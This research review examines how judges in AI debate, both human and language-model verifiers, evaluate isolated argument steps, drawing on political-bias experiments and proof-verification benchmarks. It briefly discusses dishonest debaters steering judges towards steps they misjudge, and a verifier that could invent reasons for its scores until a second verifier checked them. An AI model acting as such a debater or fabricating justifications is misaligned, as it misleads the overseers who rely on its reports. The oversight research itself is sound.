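Mathematicians also consider who wrote a proof. Several of Weber's participants said they would assume an odd-looking line was a mistake if a student wrote it, but would work hard to make sense of it if a colleague did. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* tested this by giving nine mathematicians arguments said to come from either students or fellow mathematicians. The mathematicians' assessments of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. A judge who sees only the step can't be biased by who wrote it, but also can't use the author's reputation as evidence.

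### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Isolation might also keep judges' opinions from biasing their ratings. If people rate an argument more highly when they like its conclusion, hiding the conclusion could help.

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured this tendency in three experiments, published in *Cognition* in 2025. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the first, in which participants said how much they believed eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and then rated an argument for each one. The good arguments gave statistics or causes, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the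 argument did.

In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, in case stating beliefs first had made people think that beliefs were supposed to count. The results were the same.

The third experiment included arguments whose evidence pointed both ways. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. The difference in ratings couldn't be explained by the evidence, which was the same in both versions.

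Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, repeated the basic test with 112 people and gave more detailed figures. They asked participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 6, which is very close to asking about an implication step. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than ones with conflicting evidence. Each extra point of belief in the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, added 0.20 points to the rating. From one end of that scale to the other, this comes to

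6 × 0.20 = 1.2 points,

or almost twice the effect of quality. They found no evidence that good arguments were less affected than bad ones.

The relative size of the two effects depends on the materials. Worse bad arguments or milder political topics would have made quality look more important relative to belief. But the result should still worry anyone who plans to use human judges, because the participants were told to rate the support and still let the conclusion affect their answers.

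The researchers had also suspected that an agreeable argument reminds people of other evidence for the same conclusion, which they then credit to the argument. If so, participants should later have recognised more of the agreeable statements they had read, and claimed to recognise agreeable ones they hadn't. A surprise memory test didn't show this consistently, so the reason for the effect remains unclear.

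### Is it always wrong to look at the conclusion?

A judge's opinion of the conclusion can be useful evidence about an argument. Someone who knows that the planet Vulcan doesn't exist has good reason to distrust an argument that it does, even if every line looks fine. Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that the effect of belief on ratings isn't necessarily irrational.

How much weight it deserves depends on how good the judge's opinions are. Suppose both debaters accept a step's premises, and the judge thinks the inference is 80% likely to be sound. If it is sound, the conclusion is true, and if it isn't, the conclusion has a 10% chance of being true anyway. That makes the conclusion 82% likely. The judge also has a hunch that the conclusion is false, and such hunches are right 70% of the time. The probability that the inference is sound is then

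(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.7) ≈ 65%.

If the hunches are right only half the time, the same calculation gives 80%, and the judge should ignore them.

Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer alone, so a judge's hunches about the main answer will often be of this second kind. Their opinions about a small step may be much better. Someone with no idea whether a company's accounts are sound may still know what a box of printer paper costs. This favours hiding the main question while letting the judge use whatever they know about the step.

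### Lost facts against removed bias

None of these experiments measures whether hiding the argument does more good than harm. Deans-Browne and colleagues always showed people the conclusion. Ought hid most of the argument, but its claims were about film reviews, and participants had no idea whether the claims were true until they saw the evidence. Since they had hardly any prior beliefs to bias them, the experiment could show the harm of isolating steps but not the benefit of reducing that bias. A fairer test would give the same steps to two groups, one with the full argument and one without, and include some topics that people have strong opinions about.

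Average accuracy wouldn't be enough to decide whether judges should see steps in isolation. Suppose judges who see a whole argument get 20 steps in 100 wrong because of their opinions. Judges who see only the step get those 20 right, but get 12 others wrong because a fact is missing. The second group is more accurate, with 88 steps right against 80, but a dishonest debater can steer either group towards the steps it gets wrong. It then matters more whether the honest debater can help the judges get those steps right.

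A missing fact can often be supplied. The honest debater could have told Ought's judges that one of the activists had a degree, if the rules had allowed it. Arguing someone out of a preference for their own side is harder. This difference is a reason to prefer judging steps in isolation when the honest debater knows the missing fact and can state it briefly. It is a much weaker reason when the evidence is spread over a whole text, as with the reviewer's fondness for the film about Ruth.

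The benefit also depends on where the step is in the claim tree. At the top, the step includes the main claim, so the claim can't be hidden from the judge. In a debate about gun control, a step near the top might ask the judge to decide whether a high murder rate is a reason for stricter laws. Several rounds later, the question might be whether the rate in a government table is for 2015 or 2016, and the judge's politics would have little effect on the answer. But as Harth expected, later steps also tend to rely on more earlier material, so the judge may be missing more of what they need.

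Adding context back to an isolated step can undo the benefit of isolating it. A judge who reads that the table is meant to support stricter gun laws knows which side the answer will help. Debaters could disguise the subject by calling the law "policy P" and the murder rate "quantity Q". The judge could still check the arithmetic or spot a contradiction, but could no longer use what they knew about guns or murder rates, and might not notice that a figure was absurd.

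## Do language models judge a step better alone or in context?

Ought's experiment had no comparison group that judged the same steps while able to read the review. Researchers have since run that comparison with language models, because developers who train models on mathematics want to check the reasoning and can't pay people to read every line. Models have mostly found more errors when shown a step with only the lines it relies on than when shown the whole solution. But part of this improvement depends on what the researchers counted as an error, and nearly all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

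### A valid step from a false line

Suppose a problem asks which number x makes x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5. The answer is 14. This faulty solution is adapted from an example in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025):

1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5
2. So 5x = 9x − 20.
3. So x = 5.

The fraction in line 1 is miscopied. Line 2 has an arithmetic error, since 3 × 7 is 21. Line 3 is a valid inference, because 5x = 9x − 20 means that 4x = 20, but it still gives the wrong answer.

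A *verifier* is a model that checks someone else's reasoning. Researchers can show it line 3 in several ways:

- *No premises.* The verifier sees only "So x = 5" and has nothing to check it against.
- *Premises only.* It sees "5x = 9x − 20, so x = 5" and should accept the step.
- *Full context.* It sees the problem and all three lines, and can trace the 5 back to the miscopied fraction. Whether it should accept line 3 depends on its instructions.

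*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also gives its verifier the later lines, which show where the solution is going, but tells it to judge the step only by the problem and the earlier lines.

Benchmarks label solutions like this one by different rules:

| Labelling rule | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first error counts | wrong | no label | no label |
| Every invalid inference counts | wrong | wrong | correct |
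| Everything that rests on an error counts | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In recursive debate, a judge asked whether x = 5 follows from 5x = 9x − 20 should say yes and accept line 3. The honest debater is responsible for directing the judge to line 1 or line 2 instead. A model that would judge debates well can therefore score badly on a benchmark that marks line 3 as wrong.

### Hiding the lines a step doesn't use

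*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The models had to classify each step as correct, as containing an error of its own, or as an "accumulation error", a valid step with a false premise, like line 3.

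With full context, a model read the problem and the solution so far and chose a label. In the premises-only version, it first picked out the earlier steps that the current one needed. It then checked the arithmetic with no context and the logic with only those premises. A program labelled the accumulation errors by following the links from each faulty step to the steps that relied on it.

These are the percentages of steps that four of the models labelled correctly:

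| Model | School arithmetic, full context | School arithmetic, premises only | Competition problems, full context | Competition problems, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

Most of this large improvement may not come from better judgment. In faulty solutions to the school problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of the accumulation errors with full context and 45% with premises only, but the program, not GPT-4o, handled that last stage. On steps with an error of their own, the kind a debate judge has to catch, GPT-4o improved only from 48% to 55%. Llama 3.1 70B improved more, from 61% to 75%.

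Even this smaller improvement has two possible causes. The premises-only version hid the other lines and also asked separate questions about arithmetic and logic, while the full-context version asked one general question. The narrower questions might have helped by themselves.

The models also rejected more good steps. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, labelled 91% of the steps in correct competition solutions correctly with full context, but only 51% with premises only. The larger models lost much less. (Another model, o1-preview, supplied the labels that these scores rely on. When the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with its error labels in five.)

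An older experiment does separate the effect of hiding lines from the effect of going step by step. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 solutions from six sets of problems. Half of the solutions were faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%:

| What GPT-3.5 saw | Sound solutions accepted | Faulty solutions caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
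| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and only its premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 approved almost every solution when it saw each one whole. Checking step by step made it reject more flawed solutions, but also more sound ones. Hiding the irrelevant lines as well made it more accurate on both. This is fairly good evidence that irrelevant text distracts a weak judge, although the advantage depended on the prompt. When the prompt had no worked example of a check, accuracy with the irrelevant lines hidden averaged 53%.

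Hiding lines didn't help GPT-3.5 with a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words, where it stayed at 51%. Every step in that puzzle builds on all the earlier ones, so there was nothing irrelevant to hide.

Leaving out a premise can also make the verifier reject a correct calculation. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but listed only the statement about April as its premise, and the verifier rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the list of premises was wrong. In a debate, an honest debater who forgot to cite the March figure could lose despite having the right answer.

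### Should the verifier trust earlier lines?

A verifier can also ignore earlier lines it has found doubtful. ARES, a method designed by Weiqiu You and colleagues, does this with probabilities. The verifier estimates the probability that the accepted lines support a step, and ARES keeps the step as a premise for later steps with that probability. It repeats this many times with different random draws and averages the results.

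Suppose the verifier gives step A a score of 60%. It gives step B 95% when A is among the premises and 10% when A is missing. B's overall score is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

They compared ARES with verifiers that trusted all the earlier lines, verifiers that saw only the facts given in the problem, and a verifier that judged every step of the solution in one go. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini in 2025, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

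| Material | ARES | All earlier lines | Given facts only | Whole solution at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (PRMBench) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Long model reasoning (DeltaBench) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Artificial logic puzzles | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Recipes | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

On the two existing benchmarks, PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES did about as well as its best competitor. A verifier with only the given facts did worst on the mathematics, probably because it had to rederive everything the earlier steps had established. Judging a whole solution at once worked on PRMBench but failed on DeltaBench, where the reasoning is very long.

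ARES is far ahead only on the artificial puzzles, and that lead is little evidence about debate. In one puzzle, a solution uses an invented rule, "AZ gives SG", and then a real one, "SG gives C6". All the main verifiers rejected the invented rule. The verifier that trusted earlier lines then accepted C6, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. But a debate judge ruling on the inference from SG to C6 should accept it, as with line 3.

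The ranking changed with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Judging the whole solution at once did best on PRMBench (0.68 against 0.64 for ARES), and using only the given facts did best on DeltaBench (0.58 against 0.50). So these experiments don't establish one best amount of context for every judge. The more consistent finding is that a judge needs the premises, and that weaker models often judge worse when given much more than that.

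### Errors in difficult proofs

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the first error in a solution or say that there wasn't one. They asked only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps that follow from it are right or wrong. The score combines a model's accuracy on sound solutions with its accuracy on faulty ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 over 3,400 solutions, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9.

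Human experts found the task hard too. The annotators had doctoral-level training, but they hesitated over individual steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48% of the faulty solutions in the most difficult set, compared with 80% of the sound ones. They could see each solution in full, so the difficulty didn't come from judging steps in isolation. Sometimes a person needs to know how to solve a problem before they can tell that a step is wrong.

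A year later, the solutions were much harder. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and marked a step as wrong if it contained an error or rested on one. The verifiers saw the entire solution. The scores below average the share of correct items accepted and the share of faulty items caught, so a verifier that accepts everything gets 50:

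| Verifier, 2025 | Individual steps | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 49.4 |

Like GPT-3.5, the weaker models failed by accepting nearly every step. GPT-5 judged individual steps well even when given the whole of a long proof. Distraction may therefore be mainly a problem for weaker judges, but these scores don't show whether GPT-5 would have done even better with the premises alone.

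Some models found the first error more often when they had to give a verdict on every step instead of just naming the faulty one. GPT-5's score rose from 70.6 to 76.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 66.1. The researchers think the requirement made the models look at each step more closely. If so, a judge can get part of the benefit of working step by step without losing any context.

More reasoning also helped. On a related score, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, made hardly any difference. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share, which is a reason to give a debate judge more time for one ruling before adding more judges.

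Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see. If Gemini was instead worse at seeing its own errors, then a debate judge that is a copy of the debaters might miss the same errors they do.

Research in 2026 uses both labelling rules. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) scores its verifier on finding the first error in ProcessBench, and reports that detailed step labels are still particularly important for training verifiers to find it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a verifier with the same instructions as Hard2Verify, which count anything that rests on an error as wrong. Neither rule directly measures how often a model correctly judges a single inference, given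 its premises.

*LogicTrack* (2026) comes closer to that task. A model writes its solution one step at a time and states which premises each step uses. Another model translates the step into formal logic, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows. Later steps can use the conclusion only if it passes. The check on the inference is exact, but the translation can still misstate the original sentence, as with proof assistants.

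### Grading a whole proof

Some errors don't appear in any line of a proof. Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 1 is never a multiple of 3 and argues as follows:

- If n is a multiple of 3, the result leaves a remainder of 1.
- If n is one less than a multiple of 3, the result also leaves a remainder of 1.

Both lines are true, but the argument leaves out numbers that are one more than a multiple of 3, such as 1, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A verifier that saw only one of the lines would have to accept it, but one that read the whole proof could notice the missing case. In recursive debate, the honest debater can dispute the implication step instead.

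A verifier can miss an error even with full context. *Hard2Verify* includes a solution that splits a number into a whole part and a fraction, then handles a case where the whole part is odd but omits one where it is even. The human annotators caught the omission, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step even though it had the entire solution.

When a verifier checks every step, its false alarms also add up. If it wrongly rejects one correct step in 20, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step proofs (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Someone who grades the whole proof can accept it despite doubts about one step if the argument clearly works. In recursive debate, the judge rules on only one step, so false alarms don't add up. However, a dishonest debater can still look for the correct step that the judge is most likely to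 reject.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read an entire proof, describe its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the training rewarded only the right score, so the verifier could give a bad proof a low score and invent the reason. They then trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Its average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

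They also found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one. This supports the basic idea of debate, in which an opponent points to a fault and the judge only has to confirm it. However, the second verifier had the problem and the full proof as well as the report, so an objection can show a judge where to look while the judge still sees the whole argument.

Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs without human help by having the verifier analyse each one several times. Each proof got the lowest score from any analysis, provided that enough analyses agreed and their objections passed a check. Ought's best setting also relied on the most suspicious ratings, but it included no way to separate good reasons for suspicion from bad ones.

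The same model then wrote proofs and graded each one up to 64 times. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Whole-proof grading by a model was therefore good enough to guide a successful search for proofs, but these results don't show whether it would catch a mistake that a debater was trying to hide.

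More detailed grades can help in choosing between proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a grader that gives marks from 0 to 7. When it picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 marks, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for the best possible choices according to human marks. But a debate judge can't tell from a mark of 4 which inference failed.

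A reference solution also helps, though a debate judge usually won't have one. *RefGrader* (2025) graded proofs substantially better in several stages, using a set of reference solutions, than in a single reading. Researchers are still testing how far to trust language model graders, for example in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026).

### From checking proofs to judging debates

None of these verifiers faced an opponent who chose which step they saw, and the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* never narrowed their dispute to one step. To test recursive debate directly, researchers could have two models narrow a dispute to one step, then give that step to several copies of the same judge, each with a different amount of context. Experts would need to judge the same steps, because the side that wins the debate can be right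 for reasons unrelated to the final step.

The results for mathematics probably make hiding context look safer than it is elsewhere. In a deductive argument, adding information can't make a valid inference invalid. If the premises P guarantee the conclusion q, they still guarantee it together with any other statements R:

if P ⊨ q, then P ∪ R ⊨ q.

A verifier that has all of a step's premises therefore doesn't need to see R. This isn't true of most everyday reasoning, as the Antarctic birds example showed.

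Cutting the premises to the minimum can also be a mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a set from which nothing can be removed without making the step unverifiable. That suits a proof, but in the earlier example of an alibi with six witnesses, any four are enough, so a minimal set would leave out two. The alibi would then fail if one witness were wrong, whereas with all six it could survive two being wrong. Leaving out the two witnesses raises ρ, the stability measure used in prover-estimator debate, from 2 to 4 and makes it easier for a dishonest opponent to cast doubt on the argument.

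Ambiguous words cause errors even in school arithmetic. In a problem from Ling and colleagues, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The question is how many pennies she has, and the answer is 63. GPT-3.5 instead converted the quarters into 250 pennies, as if the question were about the value of her money. Its step cited only the statement of what she had at the start, which doesn't rule out this reading, and the verifier missed the error. The rest of the problem makes it fairly clear that "pennies" means coins.

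The recipes that You and colleagues used come closest to ordinary language in these experiments. ARES scored 0.63 on them, compared with 0.43 for a verifier that trusted all earlier lines. But the verifier had a list of rules about which action must come before which, and the researchers created errors by removing something from the list, such as an ingredient. Checking whether someone cracked the eggs before whisking them is much closer to solving a logic puzzle than to deciding whether a study has a serious flaw.

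Planted errors like these also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4o, judging each step from its premises alone, labelled 87% of steps correctly in school-level solutions with planted errors, but 65% in solutions with natural errors. A dishonest debater would look for errors that are harder for the judge to find than either kind.
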